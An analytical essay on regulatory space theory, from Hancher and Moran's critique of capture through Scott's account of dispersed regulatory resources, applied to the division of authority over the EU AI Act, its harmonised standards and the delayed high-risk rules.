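# Regulatory Space Theory and the Division of Authority over AI

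## What is regulatory space?

In the study of regulation, regulatory space is the set of issues on which a society makes regulatory decisions, pictured as an arena that government departments, agencies, firms, trade associations and other organisations share on unequal terms. The concept comes from a chapter by the legal scholar Leigh Hancher and the political scientist Michael Moran in *Capitalism, Culture, and Economic Regulation* (Hancher and Moran, 1989), a collection they edited of essays by lawyers and political scientists on regulation in capitalist Western Europe. The chapter later appeared in Spanish as *La organización del espacio regulativo* (2002). Scott (2001), in *Analysing Regulatory Space*, turned the concept into a more general tool for studying and designing regulation, and Kutscher (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, used it to map the European Union's law on artificial intelligence.

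Scott uses "regulation" broadly, to mean any process that sets norms, monitors behaviour against them and has some way of correcting departures, whoever runs it. Hancher and Moran focused more narrowly on the regulation of economic activity in advanced capitalist countries. This covered both the rules for banks, drug makers, car makers and telephone companies and the work of interpreting and applying those rules case by case.

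### Public command and private capture

Hancher and Moran argue against a view of regulation that places a public regulator above private firms. Voters elect a legislature, the legislature gives an agency its powers, and the agency tells firms what to do. *Critical Reflections on Regulation* (Black 2002) calls the core of this view "command and control", meaning that the state makes legal rules and backs them with sanctions, often criminal ones. Hancher and Moran find the view strongest in the United States. They quote William O. Douglas, a defender of the New Deal agencies, who thought capitalism would destroy itself if nobody checked its greed and short-sightedness. On this view, regulation serves the public at private expense, so any sign that a firm has gained from a rule or helped to shape it suggests that something has gone wrong.

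What has gone wrong is usually called capture. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, gives the standard definition of capture as a process that turns policy away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, traces the idea from Samuel Huntington and Marver Bernstein in the 1950s to the historian Gabriel Kolko on the left and the economist George Stigler on the right. Kolko interpreted the regulation of American railways between 1877 and 1916 as a response to the needs of big business. Stigler argued in 1971 that firms seek regulation because they want to use the state's power to coerce. Coglianese, in an essay on Stigler's theory, acknowledges its enormous influence but thinks some of its language exaggerates the power of business, especially the claim that regulation benefits the regulated industry "as a rule".

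*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. It predicts that regulation will come to reflect what concentrated industry groups want, since they have more resources than the diffuse public and more reason to spend them on influencing legislation. It presents AI as a prime example because innovation is fast, firms know more than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

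Hancher and Moran object that the idea of capture assumes a sphere of public regulatory activity that private influence should never enter. The political scientist Theodore Lowi made this assumption openly. He argued that a liberal constitution once had an inviolable public core, protected by law, and that it should have one again. Even scholars who denied that capture was common mostly argued about the facts and did not question the assumption.

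### A shared space

Their own argument starts with who takes part in economic regulation. Large organisations dominate it: ministries, specialised agencies, unions, industry associations and, above all, big companies. In the English text that Scott quotes, regulation "invariably involves interdependence and bargaining between powerful and sophisticated actors", and this is as true when officials draft the rules as when they apply them.

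Big companies have a special place among these organisations. A private citizen can only obey or break a rule, but a large company also helps put it into effect. The company has technical knowledge that the regulator lacks and its own administrative hierarchy, and the rule achieves nothing unless it uses both. Even a simple measure, such as guidance on openness for doctors who prescribe drugs, needs many people in several organisations to carry it out. Sometimes the "regulation" is little more than a firm's standard operating procedure, which officials have adopted as a general principle. Hancher and Moran also draw on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued that companies in market economies perform essentially public functions. Their decisions about investment, jobs and production determine who gets what across society.

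If that is right, regulation does not divide neatly into public rulers and private subjects. State bodies and firms bargain with, cooperate with and threaten one another, and the roles of rule-maker, enforcer and interested party keep shifting between them. Researchers therefore need to explain who gets into the space they share, on what terms, and how they deal with each other once inside.

Hancher and Moran adapted the concept of regulatory space from the sociologist Colin Crouch's term "public space", by which he meant the range of matters on which a political unit makes general, binding decisions. Crouch had compared how European states let organised interests into this space. Regulatory space is, in the wording that Scott quotes, "the range of regulatory issues subject to public decision". The chapter moves freely between this definition, which is about issues, and the image of a space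 with occupants.

Organisations can occupy regulatory space and divide it unequally, so that some are major players and others minor. The extent of the space also varies by sector. In the pharmaceutical industry, both product safety and prices are, or could become, matters for regulation, whereas in the car industry only safety is. Past experience, culture and available resources, rather than the nature of the products, determine what people consider open to regulation.

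Hancher and Moran treat exclusion from regulatory space as at least as revealing as the contest among those inside it, and they attribute it to routine. Big organisations follow standard procedures that determine whom an official consults and which items reach an agenda, so the same groups and issues tend to stay out year after year without anyone choosing to bar them. The main condition of entry is to be an organisation or to speak for one. A lone citizen may occasionally block a scheme in court but cannot keep up a presence. The American consumer campaigner Ralph Nader had lasting influence only insofar as his campaigns took institutional form.

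### What gives a space its shape

National legal culture helps shape regulatory space. Germany's 1949 constitution sets out substantive aims, and courts have readily struck down statutes and administrative rules that conflict with them. French administrative courts check whether a decision was lawful but very rarely replace the administration's reading of the facts with their own. American regulation relies on adversarial procedure, while the British long preferred guidelines and cooperation. British elites also liked to regulate privately and informally, and a deferential public let them, so finance and the professions governed themselves in closed communities. When that deference weakened, government departments and organised pressure groups became involved. Firms that want to contest a rule and groups that want a hearing therefore have quite different chances of success in each of these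 settings.

The chapter's most useful argument is probably about timing. Organising regulation requires the knowledge to design or copy an institution, the money and staff to run it, and the experience to write and enforce rules. Whoever controls these resources dominates the regulatory space, and Hancher and Moran argue that whoever controls them when regulation begins has a good chance of staying dominant. Regulation nearly always starts with a perceived crisis and then becomes routine. During the routine period, the dominant organisations consolidate their position, and other ways of regulating are forgotten or actively suppressed. People look for alternatives only when there is another crisis.

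The chapter uses banking as an example. General bank regulation began in the United States during the emergency of the Civil War, but in Britain only after the international banking failures of the 1970s. These dates alone prove little, because the two countries differ in legal culture as well as in timing. Comparisons within one country are stronger evidence, and the chapter opens its discussion with two. British law restricted insurers more tightly than banks, and American law restricted banks more tightly than securities houses. National culture cannot explain either gap, though differences between the industries might.

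Sectors also differed in who had the resources at the start. When Britain created a new regime for telecommunications, the state had the resources and its agencies led. In pharmaceuticals and on the stock exchange, firms supplied the expertise and staff. Countries that regulate late tend to copy those that regulated early, because copying takes little effort and a crisis leaves little time to design new rules. They copy powerful countries most of all, which partly explains why the British model of a central bank spread round the world and why the United States, with its strong car industry, led on exhaust standards.

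The structure of the organisations also matters. American government is fragmented, with federal agencies competing against one another and against the states, and American lobby groups are similarly fragmented. Ownership was fairly dispersed in finance, limited to a handful of firms in cars and drugs, and a monopoly in telephones. Companies also differ in whether their divisions act together or work against each other when responding to a regulator. Bankers in many countries share schooling and social background with senior officials, and Hancher and Moran think such ties can strengthen an arrangement that looks purely formal on paper.

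None of these organisations can regulate alone, so they form lasting relations with one another. Kutscher calls these relations linkages and notes that they may replace those set out in law or exist alongside them. Informal relations can matter more than formal ones. French labour law, for example, had many formal provisions on representation and workers' rights, but the unions remained divided and too weak economically to use them.

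Who handles an issue, and how, also depends heavily on whether people call it political or technical. Political issues go to ministers and are argued openly on principle, while technical ones go to specialists and are handled routinely. Financial regulators traditionally treated the questions of who may enter a market, how much competition there should be and how honest traders must be as technical problems of market control, although the answers affect a whole economy. This need not be planned, since officials and firms sort issues by habit and could hardly function if they debated every classification afresh. New products and sales methods disrupt the habit. When someone invents a financial future or starts selling investments by unsolicited telephone call, people have to decide both whether to regulate it and who should do so. Hancher and Moran think that most disputes in regulatory politics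 are about who has the authority to regulate.

Such disputes are harder to end across borders. Within a state, organised power often constrains the sovereign, but an authority can still act as a "tie-breaker" when the parties deadlock and lend legitimacy to the result. The multinational arena has no such authority. States remain important there, but issues that the parties cannot settle by negotiation stay blocked at best. Later research gives this point some support. Scott cites a study of global business regulation in which John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos found no overall centre of control in most of the fields they examined.

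### Is talk of capture meaningless?

Hancher and Moran conclude that the language of regulatory capture makes no sense in a world like this. They are partly right, because if rules fail without firms' cooperation, then firms' deep involvement proves nothing about whom the rules serve. Reiss (2012), writing from within American administrative law, similarly points out that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm. But Reiss still treats it as an empirical question when a close relationship helps the public and when it harms them, and that question only makes sense if one keeps some idea of the public interest.

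The conclusion goes further than the argument supports. Hancher and Moran show that countries draw the line between public and private by convention, and in different places, but conventions can still be binding. If a statute requires an agency to protect depositors and the agency protects banks' profits instead, it has departed from its mandate. One can say so without believing in a public sphere sealed off from the private. The definition of capture that Engstrom reports does not assume such a sphere either, since it compares the direction policy took with the public interest. People disagree about what the public interest is, which makes capture difficult to establish but does not make the term meaningless.

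There is also a tension within the chapter. It argues that organisations divide the space unequally, that whoever holds the resources dominates it, and that routine shuts others out. An industry that dominated a space in this way and bent its rules to suit itself would fit most of what people mean by capture. A more cautious claim would be that such dominance is rare. Black reports a similar view, that no single actor can hope to control regulation unilaterally because each is limited by the autonomy of the others, and Scott argues that scattered authority makes capture harder to achieve. These are empirical claims, which could be true of prisons and false of banks. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, likewise treat capture as something that varies in degree and kind between agencies and that researchers have to demonstrate. They admit that the evidence has long been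 weak. An article in ProMarket (2021) even suggests retiring the term, though because of errors in Stigler's theory rather than anything to do with the line between public and private.

Scott narrows the dispute by reading Hancher and Moran as responding to European regimes, not challenging the hierarchical model for the United States. Their chapter is addressed to analysts of the European scene, but it draws on American banks, agencies and lobby groups throughout and makes claims about advanced capitalism in general, so Scott's restriction is hard to sustain. The model they criticize may also be partly a caricature, since Black concedes that many discussions of command and control set up something of a straw man.

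Critics can reject the word "capture" and still object to what companies do. In *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, a newspaper column, Carney (2026) agrees that "capture" is the wrong term for what AI companies are doing, because big business created the rules in the first place and has no need to seize them. He calls it "regulatory robbery" instead. That charge still relies on some standard, but the standard cannot be the purity of the public sphere, since by Carney's account the companies never had to invade it.

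The standard could be results, meaning who gains and who loses from the rules, or it could be access. The article *Tripartism*, online since 2018, starts from the fact that the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate also help firms capture or corrupt regulators. Limiting officials' discretion or rotating staff reduces this danger but damages cooperation, so the article instead proposes empowering public interest groups as a third party. On this view, firms belong inside the regulatory space, and the problem is the absence of anyone able to check them. This fits Hancher and Moran's account better than Lowi's protected core does.

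Hancher and Moran do not take that step themselves. They insist that it matters who participates and who benefits, and they close by arguing that nobody can deal properly with accountability or legitimacy without putting the dealings between powerful institutions at the centre of the analysis. This is good advice on where to look, because a parliament that questions only the agency will miss decisions that a firm's engineers or a trade association's committee made earlier. But accountability means that someone owes an explanation to someone else, against some measure, with consequences if the explanation fails, and Hancher and Moran don't specify any of these. A critic can use their account to show that a company dominates a space and how it came to do so, but needs a view about fair access or the public good from outside the theory to argue that it ought not to.

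## What gives an organisation power in a regulatory space?

Hancher and Moran argued that whoever controls the resources needed for regulation tends to dominate the space. Scott's 2001 article identifies these resources as legal authority, information, wealth and organisational capacity, which includes professional advice, lobbying and marketing. He takes the list from the political scientist Christopher Hood, who had used it to describe the tools of government. Governments have all four resources, but other organisations have them too, in varying mixtures. Scott's main claim is that the resources are usually too scattered for any one body to regulate by command.

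Formal authority comes from legislation or contract, and it is spread across more bodies than it appears to be. When Scott wrote, ministers in Britain often kept the power to make rules and remove licences, agencies monitored firms and brought cases, and courts imposed fines and awarded damages. (Statutes of 1998 and 2000 had just begun to let the competition and financial regulators impose large fines themselves.) These bodies also have different aims, since an agency wants a rule to change behaviour, while a judge in a trading standards prosecution wants to preserve the usual protections of criminal law, even if that makes the rule less effective. Private bodies also hold formal authority. A trade association can bind its members by contract, a manufacturer can write quality requirements into its suppliers' contracts, and British regulations of 1999 let the Consumers' Association enforce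 the rules on unfair contract terms alongside public agencies.

Informal authority is influence that comes from information, wealth or organisation rather than legal power. A firm that knows its own operations better than the regulator does can dispute whether it has broken a rule. In an extreme case, New Zealand privatised its telephone company without a specialist regulator or the special rules common elsewhere, and an official inquiry in 1992 concluded that Telecom New Zealand had in effect become the regulator of the market. The government department responsible then had to rely largely on its own informal authority.

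Scott calls the resulting relations "negotiated interdependence". The regulator needs the firm's information and cooperation, the firm needs licences and approvals, and both may need a court or a minister to act, so they bargain. Vibert, in *Independent agencies*, distinguishes dependence as subordination from dependence as mutual reliance. Scott means mutual reliance, though the parties need not rely on each other equally. Economists had long known that firms have more information than their regulators, but Scott complains that hardly anyone had used this to question the picture of regulation as a hierarchy.

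### Who sets, monitors and corrects

A single body could set norms, monitor behaviour and correct departures from them. American independent agencies often have all three powers, but Scott's *Regulation in the Age of Governance* treats the United States as an exception. In most other rich countries, legislatures make the rules, a mixture of departments, agencies and private bodies monitors behaviour, and courts apply the formal sanctions.

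Each task can be split further. The 1992 European directive on general product safety required products to be safe but left the details to others, as the EU's AI Act later did in part. A producer could show that a product was safe by meeting a standard in EU or national legislation. If there was none, the producer could use a standard from a body such as CEN, the European standards organisation, or, if that was also lacking, one from a national body. Courts and enforcement authorities turned to the directive's own list of factors only if no standard applied. Few legislative standards existed, so Scott concludes that the directive transferred the real decisions to standards bodies, officials and judges.

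Private companies also monitor compliance with rules and correct breaches. Scott's *Regulating Everything* describes how New York struggled to enforce its law against offering internet gambling to people in the state, because most of the gambling companies were elsewhere. Eliot Spitzer, then the state's attorney general, noticed that payments passed through financial companies based in the United States and carried codes marking them as both internet and gambling transactions. Under threat of enforcement action, Citibank and PayPal were among the first to block these payments, so payment companies were now detecting and stopping breaches of a rule set by the legislature.

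Public officials can often impose sanctions but seldom do. Studies in several countries found that inspectors mostly advise and educate, partly because prosecution is expensive and gives a court control of the outcome. Scott adds that much of the bargaining between officials and firms concerns what the rule means. If they agree on what counts as a breach, formal enforcement may never begin.

### British Telecom and Oftel

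Before 1984 British Telecom (BT) was a state monopoly that regulated itself and was the government's chief adviser on telecommunications. The government then privatised it and created the Office of Telecommunications (Oftel) to regulate it. Oftel took over BT's formal regulatory powers but did not hold all the formal authority. Ministers kept the power to license new operators. The Treasury held nearly half of BT's shares for later sale, so it had a financial interest in the company's prosperity. The main rules were the conditions in BT's licence, which Oftel could change only if BT agreed or after a review by the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, another public body.

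In the early years BT had more say than Oftel in deciding what those conditions meant. When Oftel objected to something BT was doing, BT changed its behaviour if it agreed that it was in breach. If it disagreed, Oftel had little or no prospect of enforcing its own view. BT also appears to have used negotiations over changes to the licence to make the rules more complex and harder to enforce. Although Oftel was the regulator and could start proceedings, BT had the engineers, the lawyers, the figures and a partial veto over the rules.

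Things began to change in 1991 and 1992, when the government opened the market fully and the old and new companies had to renegotiate their relations. Oftel tried to take control of interpreting the licence, partly by negotiating new rules. The law required only a single 28-day consultation on a licence change, but Oftel added industry workshops and two earlier rounds of consultation, in which companies could comment on each other's submissions. This let it test BT's information against that of people who knew the industry and had different interests. BT's privileged position over changes to its own licence remained a weakness until a statute of 2000 partly reduced it.

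The account rests on fieldwork that Scott did with Clare Hall and Christopher Hood in the 1990s, and a former monopoly is not a typical firm. But Scott compares the case with research on areas of British social regulation, where firms typically knew little about the law, so inspectors could bluff about what the rules required and what powers they had. The inspectors and Oftel both had formal authority, but they differed in whether the regulator or the firm had the information. This is good evidence that informal authority matters.

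The case supports Scott's view of reform less well. By his own account, the relationship began to change when the government changed its policy, and Parliament later limited BT's position. Negotiation achieved a good deal in between, but bringing in the new competitors required state authority.

### Prisons and the difficulty of capture

Scattered authority left Oftel weak, but Scott thinks it can also protect a regime from capture. An industry has to work out which bodies to capture and then capture several at once. If it captures only one, the others may notice and make up for that body's failure.

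Scott's example is the oversight of British prisons, which nobody designed as a whole. Prison visitors and the first inspectorate began as a way for central government to check on locally run prisons, before it nationalised them in 1877. Ministers revived the inspectorate and created an ombudsman after inquiries into crises. When the government handed some prisons to private operators, it added an official controller at each one, who answered to an area manager in the Prison Service. A private prison therefore had more overseers than a public one. If its controller became too friendly with the company, Scott thinks there was a very good chance that the inspectorate or the visitors would notice and raise the alarm. Charities such as the Howard League for Penal Reform also investigated prisons, without any formal authority. The companies also had a reason to behave well, because they wanted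 to outperform public prisons and win more contracts.

This is plausible, but Scott infers it from the structure of the regime and does not describe an attempt at capture that failed. His argument also depends on the unstated premise that the overseers have independent information. Suppose each of three overseers has a one-in-five chance of missing an abuse. If they gather their evidence separately, the chance that all three miss it is one in 125. If all three rely on the same report from the operator, they miss it together, and the chance is still one in five. The operator would then only have to control the report and would not need to capture any of the overseers.

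Scott's later work gives reasons to doubt that this premise always holds. He describes "epistemic dependence", in which regulators take their view of what is appropriate and feasible from the firms they regulate. He also discusses the sociologist Donald Black's hypothesis that people enforce rules less strictly against those who resemble them in education, profession and outlook. Studies of business regulation in Australia and of public bodies in Britain supported the hypothesis. Prisons are a favourable case on this account, because judges have served as inspectors and have publicly criticised bad conditions despite having few enforcement powers. Adding overseers helps much less when they all come from the regulated industry.

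The overseers also need to face different pressures. Van der Heijden (2021) points out in *The politics of regulation* that when organised firms outweigh a diffuse public, officials keep hearing from one side only. A well-organised industry could put the same pressure on several agencies. BT's early position fits this worry. Several public bodies shared authority over telecommunications, but one of them, the Treasury, wanted BT's shares to do well.

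Scott also concludes that because an agency constantly has to deal with ministers, firms and user groups, it is accountable to them in practice even if Parliament rarely questions it. In *Regulating Everything* he even argues that agencies generally have too little power and too much accountability. This seems right about the early Oftel's power, but having to satisfy BT every day hardly made it accountable to telephone customers.

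### Reform by small shifts

If regulation depends on the whole distribution of resources, giving one agency more powers may achieve little. Scott prefers modest changes that move organisations towards or away from the centre of the space, or change how they see their interests. A government might spread information more widely, as Oftel's consultations did, or have a regulator handle consumer complaints so that it hears regularly from the public.

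Another possibility is cross-sanctioning, in which a regulator uses one regime's penalties to punish breaches of another regime's rules. Officials who supervised how member states spent the EU's structural funds routinely checked whether projects also followed the rules on public procurement and the environment. They could impose financial penalties for breaches even though other parts of the European Commission were formally responsible for those rules. Cross-sanctioning suits cases where two regulators share a purpose but only one has an effective sanction.

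Enforced self-regulation uses the firm's own knowledge. Firms write their own standards and submit them to a public authority for approval. Their compliance staff then monitor conduct, and the authority checks the work of those staff. Britain's Office of Fair Trading did something similar by approving trade associations' codes, which mattered more in practice than its formal consumer protection powers under a 1973 act. Such schemes usually need a threat behind them. British governments got the advertising industry to improve its self-regulation by threatening to legislate, and the Irish press set up its own council in 2008 while a minister was making a similar threat. The British press also had a self-regulator, but it was abolished after the phone-hacking scandal, so such a scheme can exist for years without controlling the conduct that matters most.

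Governments can also change a firm's internal structure. They could require it to appoint directors responsible for the environment or industrial relations, or to set up a compliance department outside the ordinary chain of management, so that staff answer to managers who care about more than profit. The legal scholar Christine Parker has cautioned that this works only where there is a vigorous community of compliance professionals, presumably because a lone compliance officer with no outside standing is easy to ignore.

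These ideas owe much to Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, whose 1992 book describes both enforced self-regulation and the "enforcement pyramid". At the base, a regulator educates and advises. If that fails, it moves up through warnings and penalties to the most severe sanctions, such as withdrawing a licence. Because firms know this, most cases never leave the base. Scott accepts the logic but points out that a regulator often cannot make the threat credible by itself. A court may have to impose the penalty, a minister may control the licence, or the firm may know that the regulator wants to save money and keep a good relationship. Pyramids can also be "broken in the middle", with nothing between a warning and a ruinous sanction. Ireland filled one such gap in 2009 by allowing financial penalties against broadcasters.

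The economists Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller looked at dispersed authority from the investor's side. They compared telecommunications regulation in five jurisdictions to find out how a government could credibly promise not to change the rules once companies had invested. In Britain an ordinary statute could not do this, because the next government could repeal it. But British courts were independent and respected contracts, so putting the rules into a licence that was hard to change made the promise credible. Scott agrees that fragmentation can be useful in this way, but objects that Levy and Spiller overemphasise a hierarchy running from government to agency to firm. The BT case suggests another difficulty, since the licence procedure that reassured investors also gave BT much of its hold over Oftel. Whether the arrangement was good depends on how much one values investment against control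 of a dominant company.

### What Scott concedes

Scott admits that some people experience regulation as command. He answers that participants may believe an agency is in charge when a more detached observer would find bargaining, and that researchers should check whether resources are dispersed before concluding that one agency holds them all. This is a sensible rule of method, but it does not address the shopkeeper who obeys a bluffing inspector and is not bargaining with anyone. The four resources explain that case well, because the inspector has most of the information, whereas "negotiated interdependence" describes it poorly.

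Scott also concedes that the definition of regulation may become too broad to pick out anything distinctive. He narrows it by treating regulation as governing through authority, but this excludes little because he also recognises informal authority. *Regulating Everything* includes eBay's seller ratings and the layout of the Paris boulevards among its examples of control. Scott in effect accepts this breadth, arguing that much control has no identifiable controller and that studying it properly makes the subject more complicated.

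A third, political concession is that doubts about the state's ability to steer markets could become an argument for a weak state. Scott's later work presents his approach as a corrective and asks readers not to discard the state's role. He nevertheless resisted calls for stricter agencies after the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulating Everything* argues that many banks failed even to protect their own interests, which suggests that firms and regulators lacked understanding more than control. This argument is only partly convincing, because the same article reports that the Irish regulator preferred voluntary compliance to formal enforcement and at first made little use of the sanctions it had gained in 2004. Its experience therefore does not show that those powers would have failed if used.

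Vibert draws on organisation theory to suggest that hierarchies are better than loosely connected specialist bodies at detecting errors, but worse at diagnosing problems. This might justify letting ministers intervene only when an agency has made an error, though he expects that they would constantly claim to have found one.

Finally, Scott concedes that his analysis prescribes no particular design. He thinks reformers should first describe who holds which resources in a given sector and then work out small adjustments to suit it. But choosing an adjustment requires some idea of its effects, and Scott's approach describes a regime without predicting what will happen in it. He gives no rule for which resource outweighs the others when they conflict. The theory can explain after the event why information and organisation outweighed Oftel's formal authority in the 1980s, and why a change of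 government policy weakened BT in the 1990s, but it would not have predicted either outcome.

Researchers have sometimes combined regulatory space with a second theory to explain how organisations behave. In *The dynamics of a regulatory space realignment*, Canning and O'Dwyer (2013) studied how Irish accountants and other organisations renegotiated the oversight of professional discipline after a regulatory crisis. They also used Christine Oliver's 1991 typology of strategic responses to institutional pressure. Combining theories is common and need not mean that either is defective, but here it suggests that knowing an organisation's resources does not tell a researcher how it will use them. Kutscher does use the concept to look ahead, asking what dynamics to expect from the EU's AI Act. Identifying where conflicts are likely is useful, though it falls short of predicting who will win them.

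## What does the theory show about the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act is a European Union regulation that entered into force in August 2024 and sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, imposes transparency duties on some systems and leaves most free of obligations. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice. The second can include AI systems that are safety components of products, such as medical devices, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. The provider, the organisation that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market, must manage its risks, document how it works and run a quality management system.

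Kutscher describes her study of the Act, published in *Technology and Regulation*, as the first to apply the theory of regulatory space to new technology. She read the whole Act and listed every actor mentioned in its rules on high-risk systems. Some already existed, including the EU's legislators, the European Commission, the courts, standards bodies and data protection authorities. Others are new, including the AI Office, a unit inside the Commission, and the AI Board, with one representative from each member state. The Act also creates an Advisory Forum, drawn from industry, academia and civil society, and a Scientific Panel of independent experts.

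Kutscher recorded each actor's "competencies" under the Act, which correspond to formal authority. She then used other research to add "capacities" that do not come from the law, mainly expertise, organisational capacity and money. Together, these are close to Scott's list of four resources.

### From the statute to the courts

The duty to run a quality management system shows how her map works. The European Parliament and the Council have the legal authority to create the duty, and they set it out in Article 17 of the Act. The article requires providers to have procedures for such things as testing, data management and risk management, but leaves much of the detail open.

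The Commission fills the gap by asking for a technical standard. In May 2023 it sent its request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard. CEN and CENELEC cannot legislate, but they have the experts, procedures and committee structure that the Commission would otherwise have to assemble.

Their standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect once the Commission has approved it and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities treat it as meeting the legal requirement the standard covers. A provider may prove compliance in another way, but it then has to persuade the authorities that its method is good enough. Most companies prefer the certainty of following the standard,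 which is why Kutscher calls harmonised standards quasi-laws and those who write them quasi-rule-makers. The case law of the EU's Court of Justice goes further and makes harmonised standards part of EU law once the Official Journal has cited them, as the European Commission acknowledged in a reply to the European Ombudsman.

The provider has detailed knowledge of its own system. It usually decides whether the system is high-risk, and in many cases it also carries out the conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. In other cases the assessment is done by a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has approved for the task. Notified bodies therefore have both delegated legal authority and organisational capacity. Kutscher expects that only a few well-resourced consultancies will qualify. She also cites research suggesting that auditors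 tend to reduce principles such as fairness to what they can measure, which would give them some influence over what the rules mean.

Public bodies regain authority once a system is on the market. National market surveillance authorities can demand documents and source code, order a provider to correct a fault and withdraw a system from sale. The Act requires member states to give these authorities enough money, staff and expertise. National courts review their decisions and in some countries impose the fines, while the Court of Justice gives the final interpretation of the Act. Legislators therefore set the requirement and courts settle its meaning, but private organisations do most of the work of turning it into instructions a company can follow and checking whether the company has followed them.

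### Who has the advantage?

Kutscher concludes that the largest AI companies keep much of the power they had before the Act. They control supply chains that other developers depend on, and governments cannot match their technical knowledge. The same companies advise on policy, assess their own systems and send experts to standards committees. Their wealth also helps them, because membership and votes in some standards bodies depend on financial contributions, and a multinational can sometimes hold several memberships. Outsiders usually have to buy a standard before they can read it.

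The Commission's power is partly indirect. It chooses the members of the Scientific Panel and most members of the Advisory Forum, and Kutscher infers that it can influence their formally independent advice. It also writes the guidelines on what counts as an AI system, can amend several of the Act's annexes, and can write its own "common specifications" if there are no suitable standards.

The Commission also chooses which organisations to ask for standards. It left out ETSI, the third officially recognised European standards organisation, where companies can use money to gain more influence than in CEN or CENELEC. Kutscher suggests that the Commission may have wanted to broaden representation or to keep non-European companies from gaining influence, but she says this is speculation. The decision shows how formal authority can offset wealth, since the Commission could give the work to other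 organisations. This effect is limited because the national bodies that make up CEN and CENELEC often admit companies as members.

Civil society organisations have legitimacy but lack money, staff and technical expertise. JTC 21 set up a task group on inclusiveness, whose newsletter had reached its eleventh edition by November 2025 (ETUC, *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Kutscher thinks such measures spread information without closing the gap in expertise. She proposes public funding and tailored guidance to help charities and research institutes become notified bodies, and wants the Commission to press standards bodies for broader representation. She also wants member states to give market surveillance authorities and fundamental rights bodies enough funding to use their investigative powers.

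Her evidence is stronger for competencies, which anyone can check against the text of the Act, than for capacities. She infers the capacities from general research on supply chains, lobbying and standard-setting. She does not measure how many experts each side sends to JTC 21 or trace how a company changed a particular draft. Some of the lobbying evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which may be right but is a party to the dispute because it campaigns against corporate influence.

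Kutscher also suggests that the Act may be a large setback for fundamental rights, because private committees are poorly placed to turn them into technical standards. Her worry about treating political questions as technical ones is reasonable. But whether the Act is a setback depends on what came before it. By her own account, AI developers previously followed ethical codes and practices they had set up themselves, so even a weak standard could be an improvement.

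### Is standard-setting dominated by industry?

Later evidence complicates her picture of the standards committees. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 that large technology companies were overrepresented in JTC 21 and that the public could not find out whom the experts worked for. The European Commission replied in February 2026, citing a survey by the inclusiveness group in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts.

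The survey is not conclusive. The Commission has no official figures, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. An "independent" expert could be a consultant with industry clients, which is why the campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who has the time to attend every meeting and draft the text.

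The reply does include better evidence that organisations outside big business have gained a role in setting standards. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. EU grants help pay for this. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and ETUC receives €366,000. But the Commission reports that such organisations still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

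Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that countries vote on a draft standard, whereas 17 partner and liaison organisations, including ETUC and ANEC, can only comment. Comments lost some of their influence in October 2025, when CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the delayed AI standards. Under the new procedure, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary, a draft that passes the public enquiry can skip the final vote, and the committee then deals with the comments in the next version. A trade union's sound objection could therefore have no effect on the version that companies use first.

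The Commission had more influence over the drafting than its formal position suggests. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, the committee drafting the standards, but they neither vote nor write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with scope, level of detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission also refused to accept an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the quality management duty because it rested on a different idea of risk. Since the Commission decides whether a standard will have legal effect, the committee has good reason to listen to its observers. This is better evidence for Kutscher's claim about indirect influence than the appointments she discusses.

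On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but suggested ways to make standards bodies more open. In March 2024 the Court of Justice had ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosing harmonised standards to the people who had requested them, and the Commission accepts that it must disclose those that form part of EU law. This weakens Kutscher's point about having to buy standards, although the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes.

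### Late standards

The standards bodies turned out to be powerful because they were late, a reason Kutscher did not emphasise. The Commission's original deadline was April 2025, according to a presentation in the files of the Council of the EU. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and companies faced duties without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

The legislators responded by changing the law through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its preamble attributes the delay to the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The delay will also have effects after those dates, because a system already on sale when the rules start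 can generally stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly.

Parliament, the Council and the Commission depended on work that they had arranged for CEN and CENELEC to do, which is a clear case of the interdependence that Scott describes. CEN and CENELEC had no legal power to postpone the Act, and nothing suggests that they wanted to. The Commission could have avoided this dependence by writing common specifications, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so. It also contributed to the delay by sending its first request before the Act was final and by rejecting the international standard, though it may have been right to reject it.

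The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, giving the standards bodies continuing influence over the timetable. The legislators chose fixed dates instead, so the rules are due to start even if the standards are late again.

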